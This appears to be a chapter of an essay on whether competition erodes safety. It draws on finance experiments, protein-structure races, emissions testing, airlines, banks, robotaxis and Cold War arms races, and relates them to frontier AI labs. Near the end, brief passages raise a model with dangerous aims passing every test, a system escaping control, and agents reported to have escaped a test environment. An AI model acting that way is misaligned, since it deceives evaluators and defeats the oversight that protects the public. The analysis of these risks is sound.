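Lazear and Rosen's contestants compete for money, but people also compete for status. They may want a high rank so that others will admire them, or simply to feel superior to their peers. If that desire is strong enough, a ranking could encourage risk-taking even when no prize depends on rank.

In *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry*, Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018) tested this with 252 finance professionals, as part of a larger set of experiments with 657 professionals and 432 students. All the professionals they recruited regularly made investment decisions. The detailed figures below come from their January 2016 draft, which covered 204 professionals.

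Each professional started with €90 and, in each of eight periods, divided their money between a safe asset that returned 1.5 percent and a risky one that returned 3.6 percent on average but varied widely. They could borrow to put up to 200 percent of their money into the risky asset. At the end, each had a one-in-five chance of receiving their final amount.

The researchers randomly assigned groups of six to one of three versions. In the baseline version, nobody saw how the others were doing. In the ranking version, everyone saw an anonymous league table after each period that did not affect pay. In the tournament version, the top three shared all the money.

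| | Average share of wealth in the risky asset |
|---|---|
| **Baseline** | 88% |
| **Ranking** | 104% |
| **Tournament** | 111% |

Most of the increase came from people who were losing. Professionals in first place put about 95 percent of their money into the risky asset whether or not they could see the ranking. Those in the bottom three places put in between 116 and 120 percent when they could see it, about 30 percentage points more than those in the same places who could not. When the ranking was visible, each lower place was associated with an extra 5.7 percentage points invested in the risky asset.

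Average risk-taking was slightly higher in the tournament, which added money to the ranking, than with the ranking alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. Kirchler and colleagues concluded that limiting bonuses may not do much to reduce risk-taking in finance, because rivalry for rank can produce similar behaviour without bonuses.

To describe this rivalry, they add a term for social comparison to the usual formula for an investor's satisfaction, U:

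U = u(R) + γ × v(R − s)

Here R is the investor's return, u is the satisfaction from the money itself, and s is the return the investor compares R with, such as the group's average or best return. The function v measures the pleasure of being above s or the discomfort of being below it, and γ (gamma) is how much the investor cares about this comparison. A league table has no effect if γ is zero, but if γ is positive, a higher return brings extra satisfaction, so the investor accepts more risk to get it. Kirchler and colleagues also assume that a small increase in return brings the most satisfaction to those furthest behind, which would explain why they take the most risk.

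A ranking that didn't affect pay changed the professionals' risk-taking but not the students'. Students who were losing did take more risks when money depended on the ranking. Professionals also rated winning as more important than students did. The experiment can't show whether finance attracts competitive people or makes them competitive. AI researchers also work in a field full of public rankings, but it is unknown whether they would react like the professionals or the students.

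This study gives much better evidence than the race experiment that being behind makes people take risks. The baseline groups also had winners and losers, but participants didn't know which they were, and their rank had no clear relationship with how much risk they took. The effect must therefore have come from seeing the ranking. But the risky asset also had the higher average return, so taking more risk was not necessarily a mistake, and it could not hurt anyone else.

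Making results public may do little to increase risk-taking among people who already care about rank. Lindner, Kirchler and colleagues (2019), in *Social Status and Risk-Taking in Investment Decisions*, studied how publicly announcing the winners or losers affected risk-taking among 864 students and 330 professionals. The announcements had only a minor effect on the professionals, because those who were behind were already taking more risks for the sake of their self-image.

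There is some evidence of the same behaviour outside experiments. Kirchler and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Brown and colleagues, which found that investment fund managers who were behind at mid-year made their funds more volatile in the second half. The managers' bonuses, reputations and self-image were all at stake, so the finding doesn't show which of these mattered.

### Does competition make people behave worse?

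Releasing an unsafe AI system is closer to a moral failing than risking one's own money is, because other people bear much of the risk. Economists have long disagreed about whether competition encourages immoral behaviour. Adam Smith thought that markets civilise people, while Karl Marx expected them to encourage dishonesty.

Experiments haven't settled whether markets make people less willing to give up money to prevent harm. In a study by Falk and Szech, people were more willing to give up money to save a mouse's life when they decided alone than when they traded in a market. Later experiments with other designs cast doubt on how general that result was.

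Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, asked many research teams to design experiments on whether competition affects moral behavior. They randomly selected 50 of the 95 designs they received, and 45 of those teams delivered working experiments. They ran all 45 online in January 2022 with 18,123 people, about 400 per design. Each experiment randomly assigned participants to face competition or not.

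The designs varied a lot. About half measured cheating or deception, and most of the others measured donations or generosity. In one, participants solved puzzles and reported their own scores, so they could cheat. They earned £0.10 for each answer they claimed and, in the competitive version, another £0.70 if they claimed more than a randomly chosen opponent. In another, participants competed at a computer task for a £10 bonus and then decided how much of £0.50 to give to charity.

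On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by 0.086 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.027 to 0.144). If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the competitive groups would behave worse than one from the other groups about 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if competition had no effect.

The results differed between designs by much more than chance would explain. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effect has a standard deviation of 0.169 across designs, about twice the size of the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about 30 percent of designs. A single experiment with a few hundred people could therefore easily find a moderate harm, no effect or a moderate benefit.

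Even the small average effect is somewhat uncertain. The half of the designs that other teams rated higher showed no clear effect when analysed on their own. In four designs, dropout rates differed between the competitive and non-competitive versions, which could bias the results. Adjusting for this reduced the average effect to 0.066.

In 26 of the 45 designs, bad behaviour helped a person win. These designs are the most relevant to AI, since a lab that skips tests can release its system sooner. Their results did not differ clearly from those of the other designs, but the study had limited power to detect a difference, so what a competition rewards may still matter.

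The wide spread is also a reason to be cautious about the race experiment, which used only one design. A longer race, or one in which a setback hurt both players, might produce quite different behaviour.

All participants in these experiments decided alone, and most competed against strangers for small sums. Huber and colleagues point out that people may care more about the outcome when they know their competitors. Leaders of frontier labs often know each other, and billions of dollars may depend on a release. They also work in organisations, where a colleague can object to a dangerous plan or a board can block it. But an organisation can also make the pressure worse, for example by promoting those who release products fastest.

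## What competition did to safety in other industries

Studies of real industries involve organisations, careers and large sums of money, which most of the experiments lacked. But researchers can't randomly assign companies to face more rivals, so the best field studies compare competitors with similar people or firms that had less reason to compete.

### The race to solve protein structures

In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. According to Kellogg Insight (2025), a project that comes second is nearly 20 percent less likely to be published in a top journal, and its paper gets 21 percent fewer citations.

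Scientists deposit their protein structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, along with objective measures of quality, such as how detailed the X-ray data are and how well the proposed structure fits them. Hill and Stein combined three of these measures into one index. The archive also shows how long each team took between collecting its data and depositing the result.

They couldn't observe how much competition a team expected, so they predicted how often other scientists would cite each structure, using facts known in advance, such as which organism the protein came from and how many papers already discussed it. As expected, proteins with more predicted citations attracted more rivals. About 10 percent of structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations ended in a close race between teams, compared with 6 percent at the 10th percentile.

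Publicly funded structural-genomics groups have less reason to hurry than other structural biologists. They try to cover as many kinds of protein as possible, and they publish papers on only 19 percent of their structures, compared with 83 percent for other labs. The table compares work on proteins at the 90th and 10th percentiles, using Hill and Stein's coefficients from a sample of 20,434 structures.

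| | Ordinary labs | Structural-genomics groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Time taken** | 2.5 months less | 1.8 months more | 4.3 months |
| **Quality, in standard deviations** | 0.65 lower | 0.26 lower | 0.39 |

Hill and Stein attribute the differences in the last column to competition. Important proteins may be harder to solve, but subtracting the structural-genomics figure removes the effect of difficulty if it is the same for both groups. If the structural-genomics groups also compete a little, the true effect of competition is larger than the differences shown. The times are less reliable than the quality scores because they leave out the work of growing protein crystals.

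The same lab leaders did worse work on their more promising projects, so careless scientists choosing popular proteins can't fully explain the pattern. Hill and Stein then ran a survey experiment that included researchers in other sciences. When the survey described a hypothetical project as very competitive, researchers expected to work faster and do fewer quality checks.

By one published standard, about 35 percent of the ordinary labs' structures were not detailed enough for designing drugs. Later teams eventually recovered most of the lost quality, but usually had to run a new experiment costing about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that these improvements have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971. The field could correct its mistakes because a poor structure doesn't stop anyone from producing a better one.

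### Garages that passed polluting cars

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million emissions tests at 11,423 garages in New York State between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, so garages couldn't compete on price, but they could compete by being lenient. Owners whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to come back the next year, and a regular customer's repairs could be worth thousands of dollars a year.

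Each additional garage within 0.2 miles was associated with an increase of 0.089 percentage points in the pass rate, after adjusting for the area and for each car's model, age and mileage. About 7 percent of cars failed, so this is roughly one extra pass for every 80 cars that would otherwise have failed. The first rival probably had about three times this effect.

The best evidence that garages were cheating comes from the different rules for older and newer cars. A mechanic can erase the fault codes in a car's computer just before a test, but this also resets several indicators, which stay unset until someone has driven the car for a while. The state allowed two unset indicators on cars from model years 1996 to 2000 but only one on newer cars, so erasing codes worked better on the older ones. Each additional competing garage was associated with a pass rate 0.25 points higher for older cars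 and no difference for newer ones. A slightly stricter test therefore seems to have removed the effect of competition on pass rates.

Another comparison is less convincing. Bennett and colleagues identified 442 garages that tested only their owners' vehicles, such as those of police forces and universities. These garages didn't compete for customers, so if competition encourages leniency, having other garages nearby shouldn't have affected their pass rates. But those rates fell by about 0.8 points for each garage nearby, which suggests that fleets in areas with more garages differ in other ways too.

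Newly opened garages responded to each nearby rival about four times as strongly as established ones did, and Bennett and colleagues conclude that newcomers lead the race to the bottom. But new garages were stricter than established ones when they had no rivals nearby, and by these estimates they were more lenient than established ones only when they had at least five.

Competition may have led garages to pass about 39,000 extra cars in four years, or 0.14 percent of all tests. Bennett and colleagues estimate that these cars polluted as much as a million average ones, assuming they were among the dirtiest on the road. They caution that garages don't choose their locations at random, so the study can't prove that competition caused the leniency.

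State officials carried out nearly 7,000 audits in 2010 and revoked 66 licences, but this evidently didn't stop the cheating. Outside evaluators of AI systems could face similar pressure. If labs can choose and pay their own evaluators, the evaluators that find fewer problems may get more work.

### Airlines after deregulation

In 1978 the US government began to let airlines set their own fares and choose their own routes, but it kept its safety rules. Critics feared that price competition would lead airlines to cut maintenance. Rose (1991), in *Fear of Flying?*, reviewed the research and found little sign of this. The accident rate fell by 54 percent between the decade before deregulation and the decade after, in line with the earlier trend. Accidents that began with equipment failure, the kind that poor maintenance should make more common, fell by 71 percent between 1970–78 and 1979–85.

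Nobody knows whether accidents would have fallen even faster without deregulation. Between 1979 and 1986, a passenger's risk of dying was about 1 in 11.8 million flights on established airlines and 1 in 870,000 on new ones. But the figure for new airlines reflects only three fatal accidents, one at each of three airlines out of 19. When researchers counted all accidents, including nonfatal ones, new airlines generally did no worse than established ones.

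Competition may even have saved lives, because cheaper fares led some people to fly instead of driving, which is much more dangerous. Rose thought one estimate, of about 1,700 fewer road deaths a year, was implausibly high. But even a fifth of that would exceed the number of airline passenger deaths in any of the ten years before the review.

Competition could still make flying more dangerous by reducing profits. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 US airlines from 1957 to 1986. When an airline's operating margin (profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue) was 7.6 percentage points higher, its accident rate the next year was about 7 percent lower. The pattern held when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years, so it doesn't just reflect well-managed airlines both making more money and having fewer accidents. The link seemed strongest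 for small airlines and absent for the largest. The accident data were too sparse to confirm this difference, but data on less serious incidents showed it more clearly.

A later study of 133 US airlines between 1990 and 2007 complicates this finding. Airlines were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*. Managers may be most tempted to save money on safety when they are close to a financial target. Similarly, in Armstrong and colleagues' model of a one-winner race, a close contest is more dangerous than one with a clear leader.

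Fear of losing customers probably doesn't explain the airlines' good safety record. On the first trading day after a fatal crash, the airline's shares fell by an average of only 1.3 percent. Before deregulation, a crash had almost no effect on demand. After deregulation, an airline lost a total of about 10 to 15 percent of one month's traffic following a crash, mostly within two months, and this estimate is barely statistically significant.

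There is better evidence that regulation helped. The Federal Aviation Administration tightened its rules for small commuter airlines in 1978, and their passenger fatality rate then fell by more than half. Regulators can also fail, as they did before the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019.

### The dispute over banks

Economists disagree about whether competition makes banks riskier. In 1990 Michael Keeley argued that it does, because a bank with smaller future profits has less to lose by going bankrupt. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a gamble has an 80 percent chance of earning a bank an extra 30 and a 20 percent chance of ruining it. If the bank's future profits are worth 200, gambling lowers its expected total to 184, so it refuses. If competition cuts those profits to 100, gambling raises the expected total to 104, so it accepts. Deposit insurance makes this worse because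 customers have less reason to avoid a reckless bank.

In 2005 John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló argued that competition could also have the opposite effect and make banks safer. Banks with few competitors charge higher interest, which pushes borrowers into riskier projects and makes them more likely to default. More competition would lower interest rates and so reduce defaults.

The evidence is inconclusive. In 2016, Diana Zigraiova and Tomas Havranek combined 598 estimates from 31 studies and found almost no relationship on average between competition and financial stability. The results depended partly on how researchers had measured competition and stability. Both mechanisms could be real and roughly cancel out, or each could dominate in different countries.

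Keeley's mechanism is relevant to AI because a lab that expects to lose the race also has less to lose from an accident. The effect on borrowers has no obvious equivalent for frontier labs, so the weak average relationship between competition and risk in banking isn't strong evidence that competition between labs is harmless.

### The case that ordinary institutions can cope

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that societies already know how to stop a race to the bottom. They accept that such races have been common, for instance in mining and early aviation, where companies could pass the cost of accidents on to workers and customers. Inspections, liability and safety standards made companies bear more of that cost, which reduced the advantage of skimping on safety.

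Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow the same pattern, with races in particular sectors that each sector's regulators can handle. They also expect AI to change the economy over decades, which would give institutions time to adapt. According to the summary in Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they think AI safety should resemble cybersecurity, where people continually find and fix specific weaknesses instead of looking for a final solution.

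Their main example is driverless cars, where they think the safer companies have done better because they were safer. Cruise, owned by General Motors, expanded aggressively in San Francisco. In October 2023 another car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later and accused it of withholding footage of the dragging, which Cruise disputed. The chief executive resigned the next month, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

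Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, now leads the American market. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, but two companies are a small sample, and General Motors also cited the cost of the business and growing competition when it gave up on Cruise.

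Waymo's safety record in 2026 shows that a good average can hide a recurring fault. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, after three drove into a closed construction zone and another had an incident with highway patrol cars. Similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and attempted fixes, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reported that the department called the driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets. By the end of November it had also issued two safety recalls, one still without a fix, according to the motoring site Carscoops.

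There is no evidence that competition caused these faults. The case is more useful for showing how well faults get corrected. Waymo said that the freeway incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, so the regulator acted before anyone was hurt. But Waymo's first fix failed, and it needed a second.

Correction can also take much longer. Annual road deaths in the United States kept rising until the 1970s, when they averaged more than 50,000, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*. Better technology and pressure from safety campaigners then brought deaths down, even though people were driving more.

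### Four conditions for correction

Four conditions help explain why competition did less damage in some of these industries than in others: outsiders can see the harm, it soon follows the decision that caused it, they can trace it to the responsible firm, and that firm suffers most of the loss.

| | Visible | Quick | Traceable | Borne by those responsible | Effect of competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
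| **Protein structures** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little | Lower quality |
| **Emissions tests** | Hardly | No | Hardly | Only if caught | More leniency |
| **Airlines** | Yes | Usually | Usually | Partly | No clear overall decline in safety |
| **Banks** | Often too late | No | Usually | Partly | Disputed |
| **Driverless cars** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Largely | Less safe company left the market |

These ratings are rough judgements, and five cases can't test a theory drawn from the same cases. But the protein structures suggest that making quality visible isn't enough to prevent rushing. Any expert could look up a structure's quality, yet scientists still rushed, because they got the credit for being first and later teams had to make the improvements.

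Many everyday AI failures meet most of the conditions. A driverless car is an especially clear case because Waymo deploys its cars only in fleets, as *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026) notes, so there is no private owner or driver to share the blame. Catastrophic risks meet far fewer of them:

- **Visible:** A model with dangerous aims might behave well in every test, so customers and regulators would have nothing to react to. A lab may also use its most capable models only internally.
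- **Quick:** The harm might come years after the decision to skip a test, when the people who made it had already collected their rewards. Once it began, it might also move too fast for anyone to stop.
- **Traceable:** A lab's records might show how its own system escaped control. Tracing misuse would be harder if an attacker had combined several models or run a downloaded one on private computers.
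- **Borne by the firm:** As noted earlier, a lab can lose no more than it owns.

Near misses can reveal some of these dangers earlier. OpenAI paused its own training after its agents escaped a test environment, much as California acted against Waymo before anyone was injured. But such warnings are useful only if outsiders learn about them and the small failures resemble the large ones. A car that drives into a construction zone today will probably do the same tomorrow, but a more capable AI model may fail in ways its predecessor could not.

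Narayanan and Kapoor rely on more than learning from accidents. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they urge governments to invest heavily in resilience, meaning defences spread throughout society that limit the damage from misuse. They warn that without this investment, governments may have to take more drastic and less effective measures, such as trying to stop the spread of AI. They also acknowledge that many people who accept their economic argument are unconvinced by their views on safety.

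How far their argument extends to catastrophic risk depends mainly on how fast AI advances and whether its worst failures are survivable. If capabilities spread slowly through regulated industries, regulators will see many small failures before any large ones. Regulators of cars or aircraft have much less influence over a danger that arises inside a lab, before any product reaches their sector.

Governments can also create some of the missing conditions. Crash investigators make the causes of airline accidents easier to trace, and the power to ground aircraft makes accidents more expensive for the companies responsible. Compulsory incident reports, insurance requirements and secure records of what AI agents do could have some of the same effects for AI, although no insurer could cover the largest disasters.

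## Historical cases of racing, cheating and restraint

Governments can inspect and punish garages and airlines, but no authority can do the same to rival states, and scientists who discover something new may find that no law covers it yet. In six twentieth-century cases, such rivals raced or cheated over the wartime atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb and biological weapons, but held back, at least partly, over genetic engineering, nuclear tests and ozone-depleting chemicals. The cases differ in what a rival could gain by defecting, whether others could see it, and how hard it was to comply.

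### The race against a German bomb

The United States built the atomic bomb because it feared that Nazi Germany would get one first. Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, describes how the project outlasted that fear. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, warned that Germany might be dropping atomic bombs by 1943. He had no intelligence about the German programme and assumed that German physicists knew as much as his own. The warning also helped his case for a faster American effort. At about the same time, the Germans decided that a bomb would take too much work and stopped giving it priority.

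The Allies found this out slowly. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German project was making no real progress. In January 1944 General Leslie Groves, head of the American project, agreed that a German atomic attack was unlikely, but he refused to consider the matter settled. By June, Secretary of War Henry Stimson was describing the race to members of Congress in the past tense. In November an Allied mission that had searched captured laboratories concluded that Germany had no bomb and wouldn't have one soon. Groves had doubts until the following spring.

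Proving that a secret project doesn't exist is very hard. Overlooking a real German bomb could have been disastrous, so a small doubt was enough to justify continuing the Manhattan Project. Wellerstein points out that this doubt was also convenient, because the project's purpose was shifting from deterring Germany to attacking Japan, which had no bomb. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, described earlier, firms that are slow to notice that a rival has stopped may similarly keep racing.

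Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left the Los Alamos bomb laboratory on Christmas Eve 1944. In *Rotblat Account*, he explains that he had joined to deter Hitler and saw no reason to stay once Germany had given up on building a bomb. Others who had joined for the same reason stayed, he writes, most often because they were curious to see whether their calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers.

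In *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, Wellerstein (2012) relays an account by Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, that is more complicated than the popular story of a resignation purely on principle. Rotblat's wife was trapped in Poland, and he had refused to give up his Polish citizenship. The head of the British team at Los Alamos had diplomatic reasons to remove anyone who wasn't British, and Brown argues that he in effect pushed Rotblat out. Max Born and Lise Meitner also refused the work and never joined the project, as Marnham notes in *Shadow of the Bomb*, but the project continued despite these refusals.

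Germany had dropped out of the race to build an atomic bomb, but the American bomb started a new race with the Soviet Union. In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, estimates that the Soviet project had about 1,000 people or fewer in early 1945. Two weeks after the United States bombed Hiroshima, Stalin made it the country's highest priority. By 1951 it employed more than 600,000 people, many of them mining uranium.

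### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. American officials then debated whether to build the "Super", a hydrogen bomb hundreds of times more powerful than existing weapons. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, consulted its scientific advisory committee, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer.

The General Advisory Committee (1949) estimated that an all-out effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. All eight members present opposed such an effort. Six of them wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally. They argued that building it wouldn't deter the Soviet Union from doing the same, and that the United States already had enough atomic bombs to retaliate against a Soviet hydrogen bomb. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, suggested inviting other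 countries to join a pledge not to build it. They wrote that the United States could probably detect a rival's test even without inspectors.

In the same report, the committee supported other work on nuclear weapons. It called for more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield and asked the Commission to study ways of producing more bomb material.

The committee thought that being the only side without a hydrogen bomb would do little harm, while the military chiefs called this intolerable. President Harry Truman agreed with the chiefs. According to a 1982 essay in the New York Review of Books, he made the decision on 31 January 1950 in a seven-minute meeting. He asked whether the Russians could build the weapon and, when told they could, said there was no choice. His written instruction, in *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman* (Truman, 1950), was more cautious than the next day's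 headlines and told the Commission to find out whether the weapon was feasible. The secret order for an all-out effort followed in March.

Truman was right that the Soviet Union was interested in a hydrogen bomb. Its physicists had set up a special group in June 1948 to work on one, according to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*. American restraint alone could therefore have prevented a Soviet hydrogen bomb only by stopping a programme that had already begun.

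But the American programme also accelerated the Soviet one. Goncharov reports in *The Race Accelerates* that a top Soviet committee discussed the hydrogen bomb within four days of Truman's decision. After a huge American test in March 1954, Soviet physicists realised that an efficient design must exist, and they worked out its main principle by the end of April.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990) reports that the Soviet Union didn't test a thermonuclear design like the American one until November 1955, three years after the American test of November 1952. Many accounts put the gap at only about ten months because they count the Soviet test of August 1953 as thermonuclear, but that device was a large boosted atomic bomb.

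The physicist Herbert York concluded that the United States could have waited until the 1953 Soviet test to pursue the hydrogen bomb and still caught up in time, and he judged in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that Oppenheimer's committee had been basically correct. The 1982 essay accepts York's technical argument but not his political one, because a president who held back would have suffered enormous political damage when the Soviet Union appeared to pull ahead.

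The essay's main criticism is that nobody seriously studied Fermi and Rabi's suggestion. Neither country could be sure a hydrogen bomb worked without testing it, and each could detect the other's large tests from a distance. A ban on such tests would therefore have needed no inspectors. But the ban had to start before the first test, and secrecy limited the debate to a handful of people.

Stalin might well have refused such a ban. According to a 1995 New York Review of Books review of Holloway's book, Stalin suspected that American plans for international control were meant to preserve an American monopoly. Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that he had once believed an early American approach to Stalin could have led to cooperation, but that his research changed his mind.

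### Biological weapons after the ban

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed it but secretly expanded its own programme. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, explains that Britain's original draft provided for on-site inspections and banned research, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions. The Soviet leadership approved the expansion at the end of 1971, a few months before signing. The programme came to include 40 to 50 facilities, some belonging to a nominally civilian organisation.

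Fear of an American programme doesn't fully explain the cheating. The Soviet programme began in 1928, when no other country had one. The United States had announced in 1969 that it would end its offensive programme, and it then destroyed its stocks.

However, American agents had also sent the Soviet Union false messages that the United States was secretly continuing its biological weapons program. Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists that this didn't affect the decision to violate the treaty. But an earlier book he wrote with Raymond Zilinskas suggests that the messages may have led the Soviet Union to expand its anthrax production, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). The two conclusions are compatible if the messages influenced which weapons the Soviet Union made but not whether it cheated.

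The Soviet Union gained less from its biological weapons programme than the programme's size suggests. Its delivery systems couldn't reach the continental United States outside Alaska, and in 1990 its stockpiles still contained no genetically modified germs. It mainly gained the ability to make thousands of tons of biological agents within a year if a major war seemed likely.

In October 1989 the director of a major Soviet facility defected to Britain and described the programme. American and British leaders and officials then raised the matter with the Soviet government as many as fifteen times in little over a year. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme and repeatedly denied it. According to slides from CISSM (2013), a research centre at the University of Maryland, an officer delivered one of the official denials to a Soviet deputy foreign minister, who told him that "none of what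 is written here is true".

Russia admitted the violation in 1992, but talks about access to its military laboratories broke down in 1996. Three were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote in 2014. President Boris Yeltsin had promised to end the programme and dismiss the officials who ran it, but he did neither. A small group of senior scientists, officers and officials had sustained it for decades, and military officials often lied to the political leadership. Even a national leader's sincere promise may therefore not be enough to stop a secret programme.

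### The pause in genetic engineering

Recombinant DNA technology lets scientists join genes from different organisms. In the early 1970s, biologists worried that it might create dangerous new microbes. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces both the fear and the excitement to experiments, some carried out and others abandoned, by two graduate students in the laboratory of Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford.

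In July 1974 Berg and other leading scientists published a letter asking colleagues to pause. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, along with lawyers and others. They agreed that experiments could resume with physical and biological barriers to keep microbes from escaping.

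The pause covered only the most dangerous experiments, according to *Asilomar Conference*, and it lasted about seven months. Scientists could do other work in the meantime and expected the restrictions to end, though people sometimes remember the pause as halting a whole field.

A scientist who broke the pause might have made a discovery first, but would have had to publish it to get the credit, which would have revealed the violation. Commercial secrecy was also less of a problem than it would have been later, since Genentech, one of the first companies to build its business on the technique, started only in 1976. The pause is therefore better evidence that a small academic community can wait a few months than that rival companies can.

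### The partial test ban

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed in July 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The final talks took 12 days, after eight years of efforts to reach an agreement. The main obstacle was inspection, which the United States insisted on to detect secret tests and the Soviet Union resisted, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. The two sides also argued over how many inspections to hold each year, and American officials disagreed among themselves, according to the US State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

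While they argued, the nuclear tests got bigger. In October 1961 the Soviet Union set off a 50-megaton bomb, according to ADST (2016), which collects the memories of American diplomats.

The negotiators solved the inspection problem by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that this removed the need for inspectors on Soviet territory. Countries could detect large explosions in the air from far away, but small underground tests were harder to distinguish from earthquakes. The treaty still banned underground tests that spread radioactive debris across a border.

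This exception also made the treaty easy to comply with, because the nuclear powers could keep developing weapons through underground tests. EBSCO notes that underground testing increased after the treaty. France and China, which wanted to develop their own weapons, did not sign. The treaty reduced radioactive fallout but did not end the arms race.

### The ozone treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. They do the same damage wherever they are released, so each country bears only a small part of the harm from its own emissions. In September 1987, countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which limits these chemicals. It took effect in January 1989.

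The *Montreal Protocol* (1987) changed countries' incentives partly through trade. Article 4 restricts trade in ozone-depleting chemicals between members and countries that stay out. The OECD describes this use of trade restrictions as novel.

An example with invented numbers shows why such restrictions matter. Suppose that phasing out CFCs costs a country 10 and that its own cuts bring it a benefit of only 4. Whatever other countries do, it is better off by 6 if it stays out, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose also that trade restrictions would cost an outsider 8 if every other country had joined, and proportionally less if fewer had. Joining is then the better choice once members make up more than three-quarters of the market, so the restrictions have turned the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. If cheaper substitutes cut the cost of the phase-out from 10 to 6, joining is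 better once members make up more than one-quarter of the market.

Industry was slow to accept the need for deep cuts. The chairman of DuPont, a leading CFC manufacturer, told the US Senate that the scientific evidence didn't justify dramatic cuts, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. But companies developed substitutes, and Designing Buildings' *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* notes that many people give these most of the credit for the treaty's success. The treaty probably helped create the market for the substitutes, so it is hard to separate their effect from the treaty's.

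Members could also tighten the treaty. Evidence gathered after the signing showed worse damage than expected, and members revised its terms in 1992, according to the EPA, the US environmental regulator. A fund helped poorer countries pay to comply. Every country eventually joined, and by 2010 members had phased out 98 percent of the chemicals the treaty controlled.

### The cases compared

| | Gain from defecting | Could others see it? | Cost of holding back | What happened |
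|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Atomic bomb** | Protection from a German bomb, later a weapon against Japan | Hardly | Possibly defeat, if Germany had built one | The United States continued after Germany gave up |
| **Hydrogen bomb** | A lead of a few years at most | Tests yes, research no | Disputed militarily, high politically | Both countries built it |
| **Biological weapons** | A secret option in a major war | Hardly, until a defector spoke | Giving up a weapon the main rival had already given up | The Soviet Union cheated for at least 17 years |
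| **Recombinant DNA** | A few months' lead | Yes, on publication | A short delay to some experiments | Scientists paused, then resumed under safety rules |
| **Test ban** | More freedom to test | Yes, from a distance | Low, because underground tests remained legal | Members moved their tests underground |
| **Ozone treaty** | Continued sales of CFCs | Mostly | Moderate, then falling | Members phased out nearly all the chemicals |

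In the three cases of restraint, defection was fairly easy to detect and compliance required fairly little sacrifice. Neither condition was enough on its own. Each superpower could detect the other's hydrogen bomb tests, but they had no agreement banning those tests. The Soviet Union could have given up biological weapons without losing much military strength, yet it cheated when it had little chance of getting caught.

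### How well the comparison fits AI

AI differs most from the nuclear cases in its commercial value. Oppenheimer's committee knew of no civilian use for a hydrogen bomb, so renouncing it wouldn't have taken a product away from anyone. Frontier labs earn billions from the same models that may be dangerous. CFCs were also valuable, but substitutes could do the same job. Specialised AI systems might replace general ones for some tasks, but nobody has a safe substitute for everything a frontier model does. Complying with an AI agreement would therefore probably stay expensive, so the agreement would need stronger penalties or larger rewards than the ozone treaty did.

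Access to advanced chips could serve as a reward for cooperation. The ozone treaty's trade restrictions encouraged countries to join because joining exempted them. Current American chip controls on China include no similar exemption, so they may slow China without giving it a reason to cooperate.

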